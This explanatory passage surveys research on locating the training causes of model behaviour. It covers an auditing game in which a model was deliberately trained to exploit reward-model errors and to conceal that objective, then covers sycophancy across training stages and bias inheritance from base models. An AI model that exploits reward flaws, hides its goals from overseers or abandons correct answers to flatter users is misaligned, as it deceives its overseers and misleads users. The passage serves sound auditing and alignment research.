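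Raters' preferences about style can also affect a model's judgments. Suppose raters like neat lists, and answers that say "sound" tend to be neat lists while answers that weigh the disputed premises tend to be long paragraphs. Choosing the lists then rewards the verdict along with the layout. DPO does not separate the two, so it could make the model more likely to say "sound" even though no rater cared about the verdict. An investigator could test this by giving both answers in each pair the same layout and retraining the model.

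### The blind auditing game

All the methods so far need someone to notice a behaviour, suspect a trait or inspect a cluster. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a cause that others had secretly planted. At the AI developer Anthropic, one group trained a model with a hidden flaw, and four teams tried to explain its behaviour.

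The flaw was a tendency to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. The trainers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate or penalizing advice to see a doctor. They generated documents that described these errors as real findings, often citing an invented Oxford study, and continued the pretraining of Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. Then they used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit 47 of the errors. They held out the other five and removed any fine-tuning examples that gave the model a chance to exploit them. They also trained the model to hide its objective when questioned.

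The model also began to exploit the five held-out errors. It exploited new errors described in a news article in the prompt as well, and it acted on such articles more than on articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the invented documents, these tendencies were much weaker. This counterfactual retraining shows that the documents were a training cause. Fine-tuning also mattered, because the model rarely acted on the documents before fine-tuning.

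One held-out behaviour was ending poems with lines about the poem itself. The documents described this behaviour, and the fine-tuning taught the model to act on such descriptions, but no fine-tuning example showed it. Someone trying to trace the behaviour to its cause by searching the fine-tuning data for similar examples would therefore have found none.

The trainers asked the teams to explain the poem behaviour and list any other behaviours with the same root cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to the model exploiting known reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors. Three teams received the model's weights, about 70,000 fine-tuning examples, about 10,000 high-scoring examples from reinforcement learning, and 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text. One in 10,000 of those sequences came from the invented documents. The fourth team, researchers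 from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

| Team | Access | Hours until the discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Not found after more than 14 | More than 70 |

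A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the training passages that activate it most, so they can use features to trace a behaviour back to the data.

One member of Team 1, working alone, made the discovery by giving the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and inspecting the features it activated. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to reward-model errors, and the passages that activated it most strongly were the invented documents. Marks and colleagues had planned for only one team with sparse autoencoders, but they split it in two because this researcher finished before most of the team had woken up in California.

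Team 2 first catalogued the model's strange behaviours in conversation, then found a feature that was active when the model changed the subject to do something reward models supposedly score highly. Through related features, the team found some fine-tuning examples in which the trainers had accidentally left traces of the model's private reasoning. When the team finally gave the model a list of the behaviours they had found, the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model errors.

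Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's answers, as though the model were privately planning what not to mention, and let the model continue. Hundreds of samples contained recurring references to reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when a different search succeeded. A team member had noticed a made-up name in the reinforcement-learning data, and the same name appeared in an invented document. This match was lucky, since it depended on the model that wrote the documents reusing a few names, but the planned search would also have worked.

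Team 4 never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It lacked both the weights and the training data, but the data probably mattered more, since Team 3 had access to the weights and also worked only from the model's answers. Without the data, Team 4 couldn't rule out that the trainers had taught each odd behaviour directly. The task was still possible in principle, because the model would describe the Oxford study and list all 52 errors when asked about it by name. The comparison is rough because there were only four teams, and they differed in size and background.

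A simpler method might have done nearly as well as Team 1. Without using the audited model, Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into a small search model that compares texts by meaning, and one of the invented documents came 20th in the results. Sparse autoencoders had an advantage when the starting point was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with needless chocolate. The text search usually failed on such examples because they looked nothing like the documents that had caused them.

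The game was easier than a real investigation in one important way, because the training data included explicit descriptions of the cause. Marks and colleagues expect real objectives to arise from a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data, perhaps without any document that describes them. If a model approves of arguments because raters slightly preferred encouragement in thousands of pairs, a keyword search won't find a document that explains this. An investigator would have to compare the chosen and rejected answers, change the pairs that seem responsible, and retrain the model.

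## Comparing checkpoints to find where sycophancy begins

Searching preference data for the source of a sycophantic judgment makes sense only if preference training made the model sycophantic. Many researchers have assumed that it did. A developer with a checkpoint from the end of each training stage can test this assumption by asking every checkpoint the same questions and seeing where sycophancy appears. Several groups did this with open models in 2026 and reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they measured different behaviours.

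### Why preference training became the main suspect

Yao, Parihar and colleagues review the evidence behind the assumption in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that five leading assistants were sycophantic on four kinds of free-form task. They also found that, in a preference dataset from Anthropic, an answer's agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it. Cheng and colleagues (2025) built ELEPHANT, a benchmark for *social sycophancy*, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image, and found that preference datasets reward this too.

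Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how such a bias could grow during training. They treat RLHF in an idealized form, as a reweighting of the answers that the model would have given anyway:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ gives the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before RLHF, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets how strongly training optimizes for that score, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

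Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 30% of its replies, and the reward model scores every endorsement 1 and every correction 0. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 2.7, and the rate rises to 54%. With the scores reversed, it falls to 14%. A model that endorsed the claim in only 1% of its replies would rise to 2.7%. On this account, preference training amplifies a tendency that the model must have acquired at an earlier stage.

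Real scores vary from reply to reply. Under weak optimization, sycophancy rises if endorsements score higher than corrections on average. Under strong optimization, a few endorsements with very high scores can raise sycophancy even if endorsements score lower than corrections on average.

Shapira and colleagues then ask what makes the reward model favour endorsements. The answer depends only on the average log-odds with which raters prefer the endorsement when comparing an endorsement with a correction. If raters prefer the endorsement 60% of the time in nine such comparisons and the correction 99% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly will therefore favour corrections on average, even though raters leaned towards the endorsement in nine of the ten comparisons.

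Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor sycophantic answers. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 endorsements and 64 corrections of that answer for each question, and scored them with the reward models. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

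This supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that preference training makes models more sycophantic overall, since the same reward models favoured corrections on most prompts. The net effect depends on the size of the score gaps and how often the model endorsed false claims before training. Shapira and colleagues did find that one model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

Older results conflicted with the usual account. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in Google's large base models, and more after instruction tuning. But the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) repeated one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

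### The same benchmarks at every stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three benchmarks on every major checkpoint of three open model families, Tülu 3, SmolLM3 and OLMo 3. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, while the other two have their own base models.

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions and argues for a wrong answer. The score is the share of challenges that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.
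- The opinion test by Perez and colleagues has a user describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%.
- ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice and statements with questionable assumptions. A language model judges whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing.

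SmolLM3's preference stage used APO, a relative of DPO, and the other two used DPO. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These are the scores in percent:

| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
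| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, which they attribute mainly to pretraining and SFT.

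The 92% figure overstates how much sycophancy was in place by the end of SFT, because a score of 50% on the opinion test means no sycophancy. If we count only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3 had 83% rather than 92% of its later sycophancy on that test after SFT, and OLMo 3 had 68% rather than 85% of its final sycophancy.

Three of the four increases came from OLMo 3, whose score went up on every benchmark. Its largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came during reinforcement learning, after preference training. Yang and colleagues couldn't search the training answers for the source of that rise, because the developers released only prompts and rewards for this stage.

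The averages also hide some large changes. Part of ELEPHANT uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and Yang and colleagues used posts where the community had ruled against the poster. After preference training, OLMo 3 validated the poster's feelings in 87.6% of its replies, up from 74.0%, and avoided direct guidance in 83.9%, up from 65.8%. But it accepted the poster's framing in only 70.5%, down from 87.7%. The ELEPHANT score in the table includes only the first change. So whether preference training made OLMo 3 much more sycophantic towards these posters depends on which of the three behaviours one counts.

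In another test on the same posts, the models could answer only that the poster was or wasn't at fault, which makes it the closest of these tests to a moral judgment. The share of posters that SmolLM3 judged not at fault fell from 81.7% after SFT to 54.2% after preference training. For Tülu 3 it rose from 95.2% to 99.1%. These figures can mislead, because a model that always answers "not at fault" looks extremely sycophantic on this test even if it ignores who is asking. OLMo 3's base model cleared 99.7% of the posters and SmolLM3's cleared 0.2%, because each gave nearly the same answer to every post.

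### Scoring the training data for sycophancy

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. In each final model's activations, they found a direction, similar to a persona vector, that separates agreement with a user's opinion from disagreement. They then measured how far examples from each stage lie along that direction.

SFT and preference data had about the same average score in SmolLM3 (0.025). SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001), and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052). But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues therefore infer that the models were probably exposed to the most sycophancy during SFT.

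The inference is weak because preference training works on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, not on their average. The chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, but five of the six benchmark scores for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 fell or stayed the same during preference training. The difference therefore didn't predict the change in behaviour either.

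The direction may partly reflect a cheerful tone. Examples with high scores often contained words such as "glad" and "pleased", and many described named individuals. In OLMo 3, adding the direction to the model's activations barely made its answers to 20 test prompts more sycophantic, though subtracting the direction did make them less sycophantic. Yang and colleagues say their scores don't establish a cause, and they didn't retrain any model without the suspected data.

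They also note that other models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a sizable portion of the SFT data. If those models learned from human raters to flatter, a new model could pick up the habit by imitating them during SFT. Comparing the new model's checkpoints would then show the habit starting in SFT, although it began in another company's preference data.

### Gap, push and flip

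Yao and colleagues set out to solve another problem with scores based on changed answers. A user's claim changes the answer only if its influence outweighs the model's confidence in its original answer, so a low score can mean either that the user has little influence or that the model was very sure to begin with.

Yao and colleagues separate the two with multiple-choice questions. They give the model a question on its own, then again with a line such as "I think the answer is B" in front, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. Take a question that the model gets right on its own, and a claim for a wrong option. Let $\hat{a}$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the option that the claim supports. The *gap* is the lead of the model's answer in log-probability, without the claim and with it:

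$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat{a}) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \text{gap}(s) = \log p(\hat{a}\mid s) - \log p(x \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the claim. The *push* is the part of the lead that the claim removed:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s).$$

A *flip* occurs when $x$ becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as $\text{gap}_0$.

Here is an invented example in which A is correct and the user suggests B:

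| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A and B without the claim | 50%, 25% | 98%, 1% |
| Gap without the claim | 0.69 | 4.58 |
| Probability of A and B with the claim | 30%, 50% | 80%, 16% |
| Gap with the claim | −0.51 | 1.61 |
| Push | 1.20 | 2.98 |
| Flip? | Yes | No |

The claim shifts the chat model about two and a half times as far as the base model, but only the base model changes its answer. Someone who counted changed answers would therefore call the chat model less sycophantic.

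Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 checkpoints from five lineages. They had checkpoints from each stage of training after the base model for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, but only the base model and the finished chat model for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Training after the base model multiplied the lead of the model's own answer over its second choice by about two to twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset, but usually changed accuracy by only a few points.

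To compare models fairly, they sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly into five groups by $\text{gap}_0$. The effect of a given claim on a model varied by a factor of two or three at most across the groups, while the gap grew several-fold. Flips were therefore much rarer on questions where the model had a firm answer. The finished models flipped less often overall than their base models mainly because they were surer of their answers, rather than because the user had less influence.

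### Deference in base models, capitulation in chat models

When the claim came before the question, every base model gave some sources more weight than others. Yao and colleagues took ten pairs of claims, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and tested which claim in each pair swayed the model more. The more influential claim was the same for the base model and the finished model trained from it in 196 of 200 cases across the lineages and four datasets. They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while later training changes its strength.

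Some of this deference is just a reaction to seeing an option named. "One of the listed options is B" mentions B without endorsing it, yet had between half and all of the effect of "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B". In the base models, the professor's statement and the user's plain opinion each added only about one point of log-odds more than the bare mention did, multiplying the odds of B by about another 2.7. By the final checkpoint, each added two to four points in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but little more than in the base model in the Llama 3.1 lineage, which includes Tülu 3.

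Some deference is reasonable, such as giving weight to a professor's statement, but a user's insistence is poor evidence about the answer to an exam question. Yet of the claims that Yao and colleagues highlight, the user's "I insist the answer is B" had the strongest effect on models. It swayed even base models more than the professor's statement did.

The base models behaved differently when the user objected to an answer they had already given. Yao and colleagues used the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and suggests no other answer. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, three base models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in almost every group of questions, and almost none of their firmest ones. The finished models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. OLMo 2's base model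 couldn't be included because it stopped answering with a letter.

This capitulation was already present after SFT. Tülu 3 capitulated most often at its SFT checkpoint and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2's rate rose at every stage. The results support the claim that capitulation begins after pretraining, but not the claim that preference training creates it.

Naming an answer had a stronger effect. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, the models that had been through at least SFT switched to the suggested option on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61% to 100%. At every stage after the base model, OLMo 2 gave up all the answers it was most sure of. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence would be harder to move when it was surer.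 Qwen2.5's chat model did behave that way, giving up nearly all the answers it was least sure of but only about a quarter of those it was most sure of.

The contrast with base models is less clear when the user names an alternative answer. Llama 3.1's base model then gave up about half of its answers, no matter how firmly it held them. The evidence that capitulation arises after pretraining therefore comes mainly from objections that name no answer, and from three base models.

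### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

Preference training clearly increased capitulation in OLMo 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, gave its checkpoints 1,000 MMLU questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly, then objected in 11 ways without naming another answer. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO, and 33.0% at the end of training.

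They then searched the preference data for examples that could have taught this behavior. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of those pairs, usually by asking the model to add something it had missed, and both answers in each pair did what the user asked.

They also used a language model to check whether the data rewarded agreement the way Shapira and colleagues describe. Chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed the user's premise, that answer was chosen 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false. A preference for agreement in the data therefore doesn't explain the sycophancy.

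Blank and colleagues propose that the sycophancy comes from which models wrote the answers. In half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. Each of these pairs therefore trains OLMo 3 to be more like the large model and less like the small one. The large model gives way to objections in 13.6% of cases and the small one in 0.6%, so OLMo 3 can learn to give way more readily even from pairs in which nobody objects.

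To test this, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts, generated new answers with other pairs of models, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, which gave way 12.5% of the time. The table lists some of the results, with each writer's own rate in brackets:

| Model that wrote the chosen answers | Model that wrote the rejected answers | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
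| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |

The second row is the most surprising because training towards Qwen3-14B's answers nearly tripled the SFT checkpoint's rate of giving way, even though Qwen3-14B gives way less often than the checkpoint did. A contrast with a model that almost never gives way can explain this increase, but imitation can't. Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the result.

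The OLMo 2 rows help rule out the idea that training towards any larger, better model causes sycophancy. In these rows, the larger model was less sycophantic than the smaller one. Training towards the larger model left the sycophancy rate about the same, while training towards the smaller one raised it.

The ratio does not explain every result. The two Llama models in the last row have nearly equal rates, but training on their answers still raised the new model's rate by more than nine points. The 0.6% figure for the reversed Qwen pair also needs caution, because that training damaged the model. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 56% after SFT to 39%, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice.

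The training objective also mattered. When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint only to imitate the chosen answers, its rate rose to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other objectives that contrast good answers with bad ones gave rates of 32.4% to 44.5%. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* offers a theoretical account of how models trained with DPO and similar objectives come to rely on irrelevant features, and calls this reliance a cause of sycophancy. One cause of the reliance is a correlation between an irrelevant feature and the features that make an answer better. In OLMo 3's data, the model that wrote the better answers also gave way more often.

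Attribution to individual pairs worked poorly in this case. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with the method that Xiao and Aranguri had used to trace harmful compliance, but removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect on sycophancy. The result may understate how well the method can work, because they took the activations for the new answers from the DPO checkpoint, a choice that had worked less well for Xiao and Aranguri.

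But a better ranking might not have helped much. Training on 10,000 random pairs from the half written by the two Qwen models produced a rate of 14.3%. The rate rose to 27.3% with 50,000 pairs and 31.1% with 75,000, almost the same as with the full dataset of 260,000. If any 75,000 of those pairs are enough, a developer would have to remove most of them to get rid of the habit. The training cause here is the choice of models that wrote the answers, and someone reading the pairs one at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

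### Why the studies disagree

Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised OLMo 3's SycEval score by only 3.3 points, while Blank and colleagues found that it more than doubled the model's rate of giving way. The wording of the objections probably explains much of the difference. Every objection in SycEval names a wrong answer, unlike those in Blank and colleagues' main test. When Blank and colleagues added objections that did, such as "No, the answer is B", OLMo 3 gave way 97.5% of the time after SFT, which left almost no room for an increase, and 96.7% after DPO. The wording can't explain everything, because half of the challenges in SycEval come before the model has answered, and its questions are not multiple choice.

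The studies agree better on Tülu 3. All three found that DPO made the model less likely to give way to an objection. Blank and colleagues found that the rate at which it gave way fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. When they repeated DPO from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint with the same prompts but answers from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0% instead. This is strong evidence that preference training can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the data.

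Base models are the hardest to compare because they have not been trained to hold a conversation. On SycEval, Yang and colleagues gave them a transcript containing the question, the model's first answer and the user's objection, followed by the words "Revised Answer:". A different answer would be the likely continuation after that heading, whether or not the objection was convincing. The chat models' prompts had no such heading. The heading may therefore have inflated the base models' scores of 59% to 78% and made the improvement from SFT look larger than it was.

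Many of the base models' replies on ELEPHANT were incoherent, and between 15% and 48% remained after Yang and colleagues filtered those out. OLMo 3's base model validated the user's feelings in 26% of all its replies to open-ended questions, but in 47% of the coherent ones. So the increase from the base model to SFT was 58 points without the filter and 37 with it.

Yao and colleagues dealt with the problem by running each base model in the chat format of the finished model trained from it, and each finished model in the plain format as well. They found that the format neither created nor removed the main behaviours. However, their method uses only the answer letter, so it can't assess a reply that reasons before giving a verdict.

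Some of the disagreement is about what "sycophancy" means. Perez and colleagues measured whether models agreed with an opinion in the prompt, which Yao and colleagues also found in base models. Blank and colleagues measured whether models abandoned a correct answer, which three base models rarely did when the objection named no alternative. ELEPHANT mostly measures whether a reply is comforting or indirect, which is closer to style than to judgment. A model could comfort the woman whose argument was about dead promisees and still tell her that philosophers dispute her premises.

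### What a comparison can establish about one judgment

An investigator can ask each checkpoint about that argument twice, once with a proud user and once with a neutral one, and record the log-odds of "sound" over "unsound". Suppose these are the results:

| Checkpoint | Neutral user | Proud user | Effect of pride | Verdict for the proud user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | Unsound |
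| DPO | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Sound |

The verdict changed during DPO, and because the SFT checkpoint is the model without DPO, the comparison establishes that DPO was a training cause of this verdict in this model. DPO lowered the model's confidence that the argument was unsound, and its existing susceptibility to the user's pride was then enough to change the verdict. DPO did not make the model more sycophantic here, since the user's pride had the same effect before and after. An investigator who looked only at the verdicts would blame DPO for the sycophancy and might search the preference data for flattery that isn't there.

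Benchmark averages are a poor guide to which training stage changed a particular judgment. Preference training lowered Tülu 3's score on SycEval by 5.8 points and raised its score on the opinion test by 7.2. The argument about the dead partly resembles both tests, so an investigator can't infer from either average what happened to the model's verdict on it. Testing the argument on each checkpoint takes only a few queries, and adding similar arguments and different wordings would show whether the result is specific to one prompt.

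The comparison also doesn't show whether a stage's data, its objective, or chance caused the change. Blank and colleagues could separate the effects of data and objective because they repeated the stage with other answers and other objectives. Measuring the effect of chance would require repeated runs on the same data. If the base model already calls the argument sound and the user's pride already affects its judgment, comparing it with later checkpoints can't explain why. The investigator would have to examine checkpoints from within pretraining, or compare models that started from different base models.

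## Swapping base models and training data to locate biases and values

Comparing checkpoints can show that a tendency appeared during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but not whether the data taught it or only brought out something the base model already had. For example, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that, on questions a model knew the answer to, misleading cues changed its answer 5.3% of the time before SFT and 57.7% after. The SFT examples may have taught the model to follow cues, or any data that turned this base model into an assistant might have had the same effect. SFT is a training cause in both cases, but rewriting the SFT examples would help only in the first.

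### A two-by-two design

Researchers can separate these explanations with a crossed design, in which they fine-tune two base models on each of two datasets. Suppose the corpus of base model A contains a lot of Epicurean philosophy and that of base model B very little, while dataset X contains many encouraging answers and dataset Y few. These invented numbers are the log-odds of "sound" over "unsound" for the argument about the dead promisee, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds:

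| | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Base model B | −0.4 | −1.0 |

Replacing base model B with A raises the log-odds by 2.4 with either dataset. Replacing dataset Y with X raises them by 0.6 with either base model. Both models built on A call the argument sound and both built on B call it unsound, so the verdict depends on the base model, and replacing X with Y would not change it.

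Chance differences between seeds limit what the table can show. Each effect compares the average of six runs with the average of the other six. If runs of the same kind vary with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{6}+\frac{s^2}{6}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

When $s$ is 0.3, the standard error is 0.17 and both effects are clear. When $s$ is 0.9, the standard error is 0.52, so the dataset's effect of 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

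The result could also depend on the combination of base model and dataset. Suppose A trained on X scores 2.0 and the other three models score −1.0. Then X brings out a tendency that A has and B lacks, and changing either the base model or the dataset would reverse the verdict. Averaging would give each factor an effect of 1.5, even though neither has any effect without the other.

### Cognitive biases mostly follow the base model

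In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design to study 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on two instruction datasets, Tülu 2 and Flan, with three random seeds for each combination. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

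Most of the tests compare two versions of a question. In the test for anchoring, the model chooses how much of a budget to allocate, with or without first reading "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" The score runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the extra sentence moved the answer in the direction the bias predicts.

One of the 32 biases bears directly on judging arguments. *Belief bias* is the tendency to rate an argument by how believable it is rather than by whether its conclusion follows. On one of the scores for this bias, the original developers' fine-tuning took OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5 from −0.03 to 0.50. OLMo's developers had used Tülu 2 and T5's had used Flan, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that the two datasets have opposite effects. The crossed models give a different picture:

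| | Tülu 2 | Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the dataset made almost no difference, while changing the base model reversed the sign of the bias. The retrained T5 models had a much weaker bias than the original, so retraining reproduced the direction of the bias better than its size. Other biases depended more on the data. OLMo scored −0.55 on the endowment effect (overvaluing things because one owns them) after training on Tülu 2 and −0.15 after training on Flan.

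To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's bias scores as a vector and tested whether the vectors grouped better by base model or by dataset. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models resemble their own group much more than the other group. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. They conclude that pretraining mainly shapes these biases and that fine-tuning adjusts them.

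Even 0.104 is low, partly because the seed has a large effect. Itzhak and colleagues don't report the seed's share of the variation, but their scores for individual runs allow a rough calculation. Pooled over the 32 biases, about 56% of the variance among the twelve models comes from the seed, 20% from the base model, 13% from the dataset, and 11% from particular combinations of base model and dataset. So the base model matters more than the dataset, but a developer who fine-tunes once can't predict much from either. For example, on status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, three OLMo models with the same training data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27.

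Itzhak and colleagues picked OLMo and T5 because their biases contrasted after fine-tuning, which may also have exaggerated the base model's effect. They therefore repeated the analysis, without selecting for a contrast, on six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral. These models also grouped better by base model than by dataset.

### Reward models inherit values

A reward model starts from a language model, so its scores may reflect that model's tendencies as well as the raters' preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten open reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They used the models to score one-word replies to 54 prompts, half of which asked for something like "the greatest thing ever" and half for the worst. They then compared the scores for words that psychologists associate with *agency*,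 such as "success" and "capability", with the scores for words associated with *communion*, such as "love" and "friends".

On prompts about the greatest thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on prompts about the worst thing, so the models weren't simply favouring certain words. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between Llama and Gemma went the same way on both kinds of prompt, so it may not reflect values.

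The two language models already differed in this way before anyone trained a reward model on them. Both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words a higher rank in probability than Gemma 2 2B did, and the reverse held for communion words. Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference as the reward that RLHF would need to turn Gemma into Llama. Ignoring constants, it is

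$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)},$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability for reply $y$ and $q$ is Llama's. The trouble is that replies neither model would ever give can get huge scores. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores 6.9, while one that rises from 10% to 50% scores only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each score by the average of the two probabilities, which gives about 0.0000035 for the first token and 0.48 for the second. On this measure, the reply that Llama favoured most over Gemma was "Freedom", and apart from a formatting symbol, the one that Gemma favoured most over Llama was "Love".

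Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, with identical settings and data. They used either 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback. With Skywork, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and then stayed open from about a third of the way through. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones even after 100,000 pairs.

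Identical preference data can therefore produce reward models with different values. If a chat model trained with one of these reward models learned to rate arguments about freedom too highly, its developer might blame the raters, even though replacing the reward model's base model would have made more difference. Christian and colleagues didn't train chat models on these rewards, so it is unclear how much of the bias would carry over. They also used fixed seeds. Because they started from instruction-tuned models, some of what the reward models inherited could have come from Meta's and Google's fine-tuning, but the matching pattern in the pretrained models makes pretraining the more likely source.

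### Expressed stances follow the fine-tuning data

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect of fine-tuning data in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chat models, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model wrote. At regular intervals during fine-tuning, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

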